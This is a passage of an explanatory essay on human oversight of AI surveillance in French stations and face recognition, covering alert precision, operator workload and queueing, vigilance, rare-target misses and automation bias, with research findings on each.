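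Design can also help with other tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues to practical guidance for interface designers. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, and mentions experiments in which people used an algorithm better after giving their own preliminary answer. That method suits face comparison, where a reviewer can compare two pictures before seeing the software's score. It helps little with bag alerts, because the operator has no opinion about a camera's footage until the alert points to it.

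Another reply is that oversight can be divided among several people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose at least three layers: people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns and adjust the system, and people who enforce the rules. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Forty alerts about the same bench are a nuisance to the operator but useful evidence for whoever sets the zones. The layers work only if that evidence reaches someone with the power to act on it. Otherwise, adding people makes it easier for each of them to shift responsibility to someone else.

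Layers and better interfaces can address much of the complaint about blame. Elish doesn't think crumple zones are inevitable. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. Months of inquiry traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public, and press reports blamed the computer. Humanwashing is a criticism of claims made without evidence, so a deployer can also answer it by providing evidence.

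Even the best-designed check faces two objections. First, a check triggered by alerts can't catch what the software misses. Second, Green's point about legitimacy becomes stronger as oversight improves, because reliable operators make an unjust use of surveillance run more smoothly and make it harder to oppose. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly criticises the debate for usually centring on the operator. Software still analyses everyone on the concourse, however carefully the operator works.

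Neither objection is a reason to remove the operator. Without one, the system could send a security team to every stray bucket, and Green explicitly rejects leaving algorithms to run alone. Green wants an agency to justify using the tool at all, and to produce evidence that the human check works, before it relies on that check.

### Conditions that someone can test

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review may be only nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Sterz and colleagues add competence and motivation, and Wilson and colleagues insist on a demonstrable effect. A deployer could check these six conditions using records or trials. The operator with ten seconds would fail on time and evidence, although there is no agreed pass mark for any of the six.

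- Information: can the operator find what raised the alert and explain why it does or doesn't matter?
- Time: at the busiest hour, does the operator have as long for each alert as a proper check takes?
- Competence: can the operator tell correct alerts from wrong ones in a test that includes the software's typical mistakes?
- Authority: can the operator reject an alert, and pause a detection that keeps failing, without asking permission?
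- Incentive: is rejecting a wrong alert as easy and as safe for the operator's career as passing it on?
- Effect: do fewer wrong interventions and missed events occur with the operator than without?

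## How many alerts can one operator check?

If SNCF's 70,000 cameras were divided among three dozen video operators, each operator would have almost 2,000 to watch. Nobody can watch that many, but a person may well be able to check the few pictures that a program selects. That depends on how many pictures the program selects and how long each takes to check.

### Watching without alerts

Gill and Spriggs (2005) studied 13 British control rooms when operators had no detection software. In three of them, operators spotted 17 incidents on fixed cameras in more than 108 hours, or about one every six hours. Rooms whose cameras could turn and zoom averaged over 100 incidents in 48 hours. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how many incidents there were to find. Gill and Spriggs attributed the gap to fixed cameras being boring to watch and to 13 to 17 of them sharing each wall monitor.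 Operators also neglected quiet places. One residential scheme had 13% of its control room's cameras but produced 7% of the incidents.

The French trial ran event detection on fixed cameras because the software needs a steady picture. People watch fixed cameras less well than other kinds, which is a real argument for using software on them.

More staff would also help, but control rooms rarely had enough. For *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), Keval and Sasse observed and interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers at 13 sites and found too many cameras and too few operators. *Looking for trouble* (2013) describes a Scottish police room where two operators had about 100 cameras on 47 monitors.

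*Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) reports that most of the literature it reviewed puts the limit at 16 pictures per person, though it found the evidence thin. *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays* reports a study of prison cameras in which viewers detected 83% of suspicious events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen. At one site in the 2012 review, three operators shared 1,100 views. After reporting an incident to the police, they switched to other cameras without waiting for officers to arrive, because those cameras had gone unwatched for too long.

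An operator can miss suspicious behaviour even on a single screen. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people to watch film of an alley and report anything suspicious. About half were soldiers who monitored cameras as part of their job. In the foreground, a group quarrelled and one of them stole a bicycle. Some viewers' film also showed a woman in the background putting down a parcel and leaving while this happened. Afterwards, 55% of those viewers failed to describe her correctly, and 24% had noticed nobody in the background. The soldiers did no better than the civilians.

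In a pilot test, though, all ten people told to look for the woman saw her. An alert helps an operator in the same way, by identifying the camera and the type of event.

### From error rates to alerts

An alert is worth having only if it is right often enough, and a good detector does not guarantee that. Precision depends on three quantities:

- the base rate *b*, the share of everything examined that is what the system is looking for;
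- the detection rate *d*, the share of those targets that the system flags;
- the false positive rate *f*, the share of everything else that it flags by mistake.

If *N* people walk past, *N* × *b* of them are targets and the system flags *N* × *b* × *d*. The remaining *N* × (1 − *b*) people produce *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts removes *N*:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

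Suppose 100,000 people pass a set of cameras and the police are looking for ten of them. If the system detects 90% of those ten, it flags nine. The number of false alerts depends on the other 99,990 people.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

Eleven out of twelve alerts from the system in the first row are wrong, even though a provider could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate because it classifies all but about a hundred of the 100,000 people correctly. A perfect detection rate would add only one true alert and raise precision from 8% to 9%. The false positive rate and the base rate matter far more. If only one of the ten people came by that day, precision would fall below 1%.

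The number of false alerts is harder to judge for video detectors, because they check images rather than passers-by. A system that checks 300 cameras once a second makes about 26 million checks a day. If it wrongly raised an alert on one check in a million, operators would get about 26 false alerts a day. A false positive rate is therefore of little use until the provider specifies what it is a percentage of.

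These errors also tend to come in clusters, because software that mistakes a puddle for a bag will still do so a second later. For RATP, the provider set a minimum interval between alerts of the same type from the same zone of the same camera. According to the Comité d'évaluation, RATP had the provider shorten this interval to 30 seconds, because a longer one might hide a new event in a crowded station. At that setting, a single puddle could still trigger up to 120 alerts an hour.

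### Workload and waiting

The workload is the time that the alerts require divided by the time that the operators have:

load = (alerts per hour × seconds per alert) / (3,600 × number of operators)

At the Cannes film festival in 2024, the software raised about 119 alerts an hour for the one officer on duty. If each check takes 45 seconds, roughly the officers' actual pace, checking an hour's alerts takes 89 minutes, a load of about 1.5. One operator must either leave a third of the alerts unopened or cut each check to 30 seconds, including the time to find the object and fill in the log.

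An operator with a load below 1 can still fall behind for a while, because alerts arrive unevenly and the operator can't use a quiet minute to check an alert that hasn't come yet. At a load of 80%, the operator has 12 spare minutes in the hour. If a burst of four extra alerts adds three minutes of work, the operator needs about a quarter of an hour to catch up while the usual alerts continue to come in. At 95%, the same burst takes an hour to clear.

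Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate for one operator when alerts arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others:

average wait = seconds per alert × load / (1 − load)

With an average check of 45 seconds, the waits are as follows.

| Alerts per hour | Load | Average wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 64 | 80% | 3 minutes |
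| 72 | 90% | nearly 7 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | over 14 minutes |

Going from 64 alerts an hour to 76 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. If every check took exactly 45 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same factor. Real waits may be longer, because rain or a departing crowd can trigger several cameras at once.

By the same arithmetic, two operators sharing one queue at 119 alerts an hour would have a load of 74% and an average wait of just under a minute. A third operator would cut the wait to about seven seconds.

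Some alerts lose their value within minutes. SNCF did not use the software in stations where no staff could reach the scene in time, because an alert about someone crossing the tracks is no use if the nearest agent is several minutes away. A long queue of alerts in the control room causes the same delay, even when an agent is standing on the platform.

Checking alerts also takes time that an operator could spend looking for what the software has missed, and at full load no time is left for that. Arranging the screens so that operators can do both jobs may not help much. Schreibers and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators had an extra monitor for noticing new incidents while they dealt with an earlier one. The operators found this comfortable but did not perform better.

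### Long watches

In the formula, an operator checks the two-hundredth alert as well as the first. Psychologists have doubted this since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British operators were missing German submarines on airborne radar. He published the first major laboratory results in 1948. People watching for occasional brief signals missed more of them as the session went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour.

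People's performance tends to decline the longer they monitor for signals, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on it. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and slow reactions. The evidence therefore supports short breaks more than instructions to stay alert.

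The cause is less certain. One explanation is that people remain just as able to tell a signal from its background but grow less willing to report a doubtful one, so they raise fewer false alarms but also miss more signals. Another is that they become worse at telling the two apart. Experiments published in 1963 supported both views. Klein and Feltmate add a third explanation, that people stop attending to the screen for part of the time. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say that explaining it remains a central problem.

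The vigilance decrement may not apply equally to every part of an operator's job. In the experiment with the parcel, people who had watched for 43 minutes did no worse than those who had watched for two. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that they may have relaxed while the alley was quiet and concentrated again once the quarrel began. An alert might revive attention in a similar way. If so, the decrement matters most for cameras that raise no alert, because nothing prompts the operator to check them.

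### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated luggage. According to Näsholm and colleagues, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the bags contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found the same effect when people searched for several kinds of target at once. They took longer to find the rarer kinds and missed them more often.

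The effect can be larger than in the original experiment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of pictures or fewer. Real searches are harder still because targets are rarer. They appear in well under 1% of airport baggage checks and cancer screenings, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

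A system's precision is the prevalence of targets among the alerts an operator checks. At 8% precision, the operator is in much the same position as Wolfe's volunteers when a tenth of the bags held a target. If the operator missed 16% of targets, as they did, he or she would dismiss one or two of the nine true alerts. At 47% precision, the comparable miss rate is about 7%, and the operator would probably dismiss fewer than one. Cutting false alerts therefore saves time and may also make each check more reliable. These miss rates come from laboratory searches of luggage, so they indicate the direction of the effect better than its size in a station. The 8% prevalence is realistic, since SNCF considered 21 of its 270 abandoned-object alerts (8%) relevant during the Olympics.

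Even a mediocre detector improves on unaided search here, because one in twelve alerts is for a person the operator is looking for, compared with one in 10,000 of all 100,000 passers-by.

Remedies have proved hard to find. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got better results by scattering known targets through the task, though mainly for the kind of target they inserted.

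In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either a tenth or half of the searches. If mind wandering is also the main reason control room operators miss rare targets, giving them more time for each alert would not be enough, because an operator can spend 45 seconds on a picture while thinking about something else.

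### Crying wolf

An operator who expects an alert to be false may hardly look at it. This is the "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms make people respond more slowly or not at all. It differs from the low-prevalence effect, in which people do search but miss targets that rarely appear.

With nine true alerts and 100 false ones, an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 92% of the time and never have a queue, but would miss all nine people. A manager who judged staff by their share of correct decisions, or by how fast they cleared the screen, would reward them for dismissing alerts unseen, which makes the check worthless.

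The Comité d'évaluation says that too many false positives made users lose trust in the software. This observation from a trial does not measure how people's responses changed. SNCF, however, insisted that its operators accepted the errors well, although about two-thirds of its abandoned-object alerts over the whole trial were false. It had only 1,552 alerts to deal with in 56 days, or about 28 a day. Operators may tolerate low precision when alerts are few but lose patience at the same precision when one arrives every half minute.

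In computer security, where volumes are larger, analysts sift through alerts about suspicious network traffic. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) describes this work as tedious and monotonous, with most of the alerts false. It treats the work as a vigilance task, even though every item on the screen is an alert. So alerts may not keep operators attentive for long if they come all day and are usually false.

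False alerts can also have the opposite effect, leading a busy operator to trust the system too much (automation bias) and forward every alert. Either habit would look like human review in the log.

### What a higher threshold hides

Raising the system's threshold is the quickest way to reduce an operator's workload. Cannes raised it for events after the festival, and managers and officers described the drop in false alerts as a decisive improvement.

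Raising the threshold can greatly increase the number of misses. In the example with 100,000 passers-by, suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% but also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to check | 109 | 16 |
| Precision | 8% | 38% |
| Sought people flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Sought people never flagged | 1 | 4 |

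The change looks like an improvement to the operator, who receives fewer alerts, finds that a larger share of them are correct, and has time to check each one properly. The three additional misses never appear on the screen, so the operator cannot find them by checking the 16 alerts more carefully.

The lower threshold isn't always better, however. If an overloaded operator opens only two-thirds of the 109 alerts, in no particular order, about six of the nine true ones will be among them, the same number as with the higher threshold. The hurried operator is also likely to make more mistakes in judging them. The best threshold therefore depends on how many people are on duty, and a deployer that changes either the threshold or the staffing should reconsider the other.

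Raising the threshold can also hide a control room's staff shortage. Unopened alerts stay in the log, where a manager can count them and ask for more staff, but a target that scores below the threshold produces no alert.

During the Olympics, RATP set the speed at which a crowd movement would trigger an alert so high that it received none. The lack of alerts might mean that no dangerous movement took place or that the software would have missed one, and the settings made it impossible to tell which.

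Other ways of reducing alerts have similar drawbacks. The Comité d'évaluation mentions a longer interval between alerts, which can hide a second event, and switching off the analysis at night when nobody is there to respond. Switching it off is sensible for workload, but it limits monitoring to staffed hours, even though incidents on the tracks can happen at other times.

### Would better software solve the problem?

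A better detector can raise precision without increasing misses, which moving the threshold can't do. In the example, precision rises from 8% to 47% if the false positive rate falls tenfold and the detection rate stays the same. A provider can achieve this with training pictures from the stations where the software will run, or with better-placed cameras. Settings also matter. The model in the French trial was frozen, but results still improved as the trial went on, which the Comité d'évaluation attributes to better calibration, more practised staff and smoother relations with the providers.

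Overload is not inevitable. SNCF's 28 alerts a day came from at most 300 cameras at a time. If SNCF extended the software to all 11,000 cameras in its Paris-region stations, the same rate per camera would produce about 1,000 alerts a day, or 42 an hour. At 45 seconds each, they would occupy one operator for a little over half of each hour. The real load could be higher, because different cameras produce different errors and the busiest hour matters more than the average, but a company with dozens of operators can manage it.

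It is unclear what those settings missed. SNCF checked the incidents reported to its command post and found none that the software should have caught on the cameras and dates in question. This is better than no check, but incident reports contain only what somebody noticed.

Deployers may also use a more accurate detector on more cameras. A detector with a tenth of the false positives produces as many false alerts as before if it runs on ten times as many cameras. Cost limited this expansion at SNCF, which paid for a licence per camera and would have needed more servers. As licences and servers become cheaper, the operator's time may become the main limit.

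Automatic triage puts a second program between the detector and the operator. Its safest use is merging repeated alerts about the same bench, provided they really concern the same bench. It can also rank alerts by urgency, so that the operator checks a fire before a bucket. But ranking doesn't reduce the amount of work, and at a load of 1.5 the operator will never check the lowest third of the list.

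The third job is to discard alerts without showing them to a person. Suppose the second program removes 90 of the 100 false alerts and one of the nine true ones. The operator then gets 18 alerts, of which eight are correct, a precision of 44%. To do this, the program needs evidence beyond the detector's score, such as a longer stretch of video or the view from the next camera. Discarding alerts with low scores would only have the same effect as raising the detector's threshold. A modern image model might easily recognise a bench. Finding a suitcase's owner on another camera is also technically possible, but it could require similarity search, which the 2023 French law did not provide for.

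With triage, the operator remains responsible for the 18 alerts, but whoever approves the second program's settings decides what happens to the other 91. Checking a sample of the discarded alerts would show how many were correct, but somebody must have time to do it.

Very high precision would create a new difficulty for the operator. If 99 out of 100 alerts are correct, the operator's job is to catch the one that is wrong, and people are likely to miss errors that rare.

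## Do people notice when the system is wrong?

Even an operator with plenty of time for each alert may rely too much on the software. This automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, such as by sending a security team to a suitcase whose owner is standing next to it. In an omission error, the operator does nothing because the system raised no alert, such as when an abandoned bag is visible on a screen but the software hasn't flagged it.

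Researchers can test for commission errors by giving people a wrong recommendation and counting how many follow it. Omission errors are harder to establish because people also miss things without the system, so researchers need a second group that faces the same events without it.

### Flying with and without a computer's advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made this comparison with a simulated flight task. Half of the 80 student volunteers had an automated aid and the others relied only on their instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid monitored the simulated aircraft and recommended what to do, and it was usually right. Both groups could see the instruments, which were always right.

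When the computer failed to flag an event, volunteers using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, volunteers followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

General carelessness can't explain the missed events, because the group without the computer caught nearly all of them. *Automation*, a report on a comparison of this kind, draws the same conclusion about omission errors. It also finds that people with the aid did modestly better on events where the aid worked.

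An aid can therefore be worth having even if it makes people miss more of what it fails to flag. Suppose people respond to every event the aid flags and to 59% of those it doesn't. The aid would have to flag about 93% of events for them to match the 97% that the unaided group caught. But those volunteers had only a few gauges to check. Nobody watching hundreds of fixed cameras would catch 97% of incidents unaided, so a station's software can flag far fewer than 93% of them and still help.

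### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and research on complacency, which means monitoring an automated process too little. They argue that attention is central to both. People become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Attending to the manual tasks is often sensible, and freeing people to do so is one reason for automating. But an operator who rarely checks the automated task is likely to miss its failures.

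Trust is another cause. Suppose an officer passes on 200 correct face matches without comparing the pictures. Nothing goes wrong, so comparing them seems less necessary each time. An obvious failure can break the habit, but only if the officer hears about it. Operators quickly learn when an abandoned-bag alert is false, because they can see that the bag has an owner. They get no such feedback about bags the software missed.

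People may also feel less responsible when they share a task. In groups, they often put in less effort if they expect others to do the work, and they may treat a computer as one of those others. Adding a second person doesn't reliably help, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They also found it in both novices and experts.

### Choosing a face from a list

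People can fail to correct face recognition software simply because the faces are too hard to compare. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this with Australian passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Passport officers use face recognition to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software compares the new photograph with the database and lists the most similar faces, and the officer decides whether one of them is the applicant.

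In the main experiment, each participant saw an applicant's photograph with a list of eight candidates and had up to 18 seconds to pick the matching face or say that there was none. Half of the lists contained a match. Participants did this 180 times.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who check lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
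| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, yet did no better than untrained people. Officers who had worked at the passport office longer were no more accurate, although individual accuracy in the experiment ranged from 20% to 85%. An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found much the same. Officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

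The time limit is probably not the main reason for the low scores. In a similar experiment without one, students got between 39% and 45% right, depending on the age of the applicants. White, Dunn and colleagues point to the software's ability to search more than a million photographs. It picks the eight faces that most resemble the applicant, so even the wrong candidates look similar to the applicant. The passport photographs of the same person were also taken several years apart.

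The examiners were less likely than everyone else to pick the wrong face, but when the list contained the applicant, they were just as likely to say that it didn't. Using examiners might therefore protect innocent applicants from suspicion without catching many more of the frauds that other staff overlook. Only seven examiners took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the experiment can't separate the effect of their training from that of natural ability.

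### How a label shifts a judgement

Some systems give a verdict rather than a list of candidates for a person to judge. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. For every pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels gave no information about whether the photographs matched.

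The analysis separates two ways in which a label could affect people. It might distract them from the faces, so that they become worse at telling people apart. Or they might see the faces just as well but need less resemblance before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, measures these separately:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

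*H* is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means people say "same" more readily.

| Label | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
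| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The two labels clearly moved the criterion in opposite directions, but the differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. So the volunteers were no worse at telling faces apart, and asking them to look harder might not have helped. This result doesn't contradict the role of attention in busier jobs, because these volunteers had only one task and no time limit.

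When the two people were different, 25% of volunteers who saw the label "same person" said they were the same person, compared with 17% of those who saw "different people". So the label didn't change most people's answers. But if an officer stops someone because of a match, those eight extra errors per hundred affect people the software has already misidentified.

The volunteers were as strongly influenced by another human's verdict as by a computer's, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. If the second reviewer knows what the first one decided, that may sway them just as the software's answer would.

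The algorithm's influence grows when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports in its title that time pressure has a similar effect, which suggests that a long queue of alerts makes each check worse as well as delaying it.

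### Experts and accurate systems

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts working in their own field. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced dropped from 80% to 20%, so experience gave only partial protection.

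Other clinicians benefited greatly from software but still followed some of its mistakes. In a randomised crossover study, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose knee ligament ruptures from MRI scans both with and without AI assistance. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability law, cites the study's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI. Bauer treats this as an example of the failure that the AI Act's oversight rules anticipate but can't prevent.

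The 45.5%, however, is a share of a small number of errors. The clinicians' accuracy rose from about 87% without the AI to 96% with it, so their errors fell from about 13 in every 100 diagnoses to fewer than four. The software caused one or two of those. Automation bias was behind a large share of the remaining errors, but removing the AI would have led to many more.

### When does a reviewer improve the result?

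Whether a human check improves on the software alone depends on how many of its errors people correct and how many of its correct answers they overrule. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *k* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes:

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*

The reviewer reduces errors only if *e* × *k* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *r*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *k* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *r* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer makes the overall result worse by changing more than about 2.6% of the correct answers. If two-thirds of the alerts are false, as with SNCF's abandoned-object alerts,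 a reviewer who dismisses half of the false alerts reduces errors unless they also dismiss every true one.

The formula weights all errors equally. An organisation should not, because dismissing an alert about a dangerous bag is far worse than sending someone to look at a bucket. But the formula does show why human review can work well for a crude bag detector and badly for an accurate face matcher. The face matcher makes few errors for reviewers to correct, and they may wrongly overturn some of its many correct answers.

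Results from face matching fit this pattern. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* finds that software helps people catch the rare cases in which two photographs show different people, but can also bias them. It reviews earlier experiments and describes the joint performance of people and software as far from ideal. People and software together can outperform either alone only if people correct the software's errors and defer to it when they are wrong themselves. This is hard if both make mistakes on the same faces. Howard and colleagues suggest developing algorithms whose errors are easier for people to spot, which might improve joint performance even if the algorithms were no more accurate.

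### People also ignore good advice

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online participants to estimate how likely defendants were to fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made more accurate estimates than those who didn't, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. They couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was, or how accurate they were themselves.

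Seeing the score raised participants' estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. A human check can therefore add a bias that isn't in the software, because people choose which scores to follow and how closely.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar but larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Between June and August 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose repeatedly between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

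One group chose without help. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" AI, which took both into account and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants followed the two systems equally often, even though the researchers had warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

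The participants didn't follow either system very often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice, and no automation bias.

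The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, and those with the generic AI favoured men. By ignoring most of the system's advice, professionals reduced its discrimination but didn't remove it, because a system that changes only a few choices will still shift the total if it always favours the same group. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since a biased system acting alone would have favoured men more consistently.

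Some people follow advice only when it suits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But in the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

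The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Joint Research Centre's evidence is also mixed. Its participants favoured the kinds of applicants they had said they preferred, but they did so just as much without an AI as with either one. Selective adherence is therefore a plausible risk for a police officer who reads a risk flag, although the experiments don't establish how common it is.

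### What reduces automation bias?

Warnings are easy to give, and the AI Act relies partly on them by requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this requirement. The evidence that warnings work is poor. In an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, the on-screen labels for pairs of faces were right in 60% of cases, wrong in 20% and "unresolved" in the rest. People followed the labels even when the researchers had told them to ignore them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received a more specific warning about discrimination, but they were still no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude that instructions can't prevent automation bias.

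They say the same about training, but some kinds do help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. Seeing the system fail counters the trust that people learn from seeing it succeed. A training course for station operators could include bags that the software has missed.

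The number of automation errors people make also depends on what they are held accountable for. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer of these errors among people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

Explanations help people notice errors less than their popularity with designers suggests. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The Joint Research Centre's interface graded each characteristic of an applicant, so participants could see that the generic AI marked women down, but they still followed it as often as the fair one. The box that RATP wanted around the suitcase is a more useful explanation because it makes the software's output easier to check.

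In an experiment on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a system but didn't make the final decisions more accurate. People need some knowledge of their own for cases where the system's confidence is low. Scores can also mislead when the system gives a wrong answer a high score, as face recognition may do with two people who look alike.

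There is better evidence for having people decide before they see the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs with 199 people: having them decide first, making them wait for the AI's suggestion, and making them ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But participants liked them least, and an organisation under pressure to clear a queue might soon switch them off. In a second 2019 study, Green and Chen found that people predicted more accurately if they made their own estimate before seeing the risk score, but were still poor at judging when the score was wrong.

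Deciding before seeing the algorithm's result keeps a person's judgement independent of it. Howard and colleagues describe a stricter version in which an examiner judges the faces without the algorithm's result and a third party combines the two answers. Earlier research on face comparison had shown gains from combining judgements in this way. The stricter version suits an investigation that lasts weeks better than a border queue, where officers have seconds to decide.

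Independent judgements can also come from several people. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a simulated recruitment exercise based on the Australian passport task. Choosing people by their scores on screening tests improved accuracy by only 7%, and statistically combining several people's separate answers improved it more. Letting people discuss a case may help less. In research cited by Howard and colleagues, pairs who matched faces together did no better than their better member or fell short of what two independent judgements should achieve.

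Another approach is to hide the system's answer when it is most likely to mislead. From the results of their 40 clinicians, Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that often misled people. They estimated that withholding those outputs would cut automation bias by about 42%, but they calculated this from existing data, not from a trial in which the outputs were withheld. In a station, hiding an uncertain alert would have a serious drawback, because the operator might then never look at the camera.

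Checking more doesn't always help either. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. An operator could similarly concentrate on the cameras where the detector often fails, provided somebody has measured which ones those are.

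### From the laboratory to the control room

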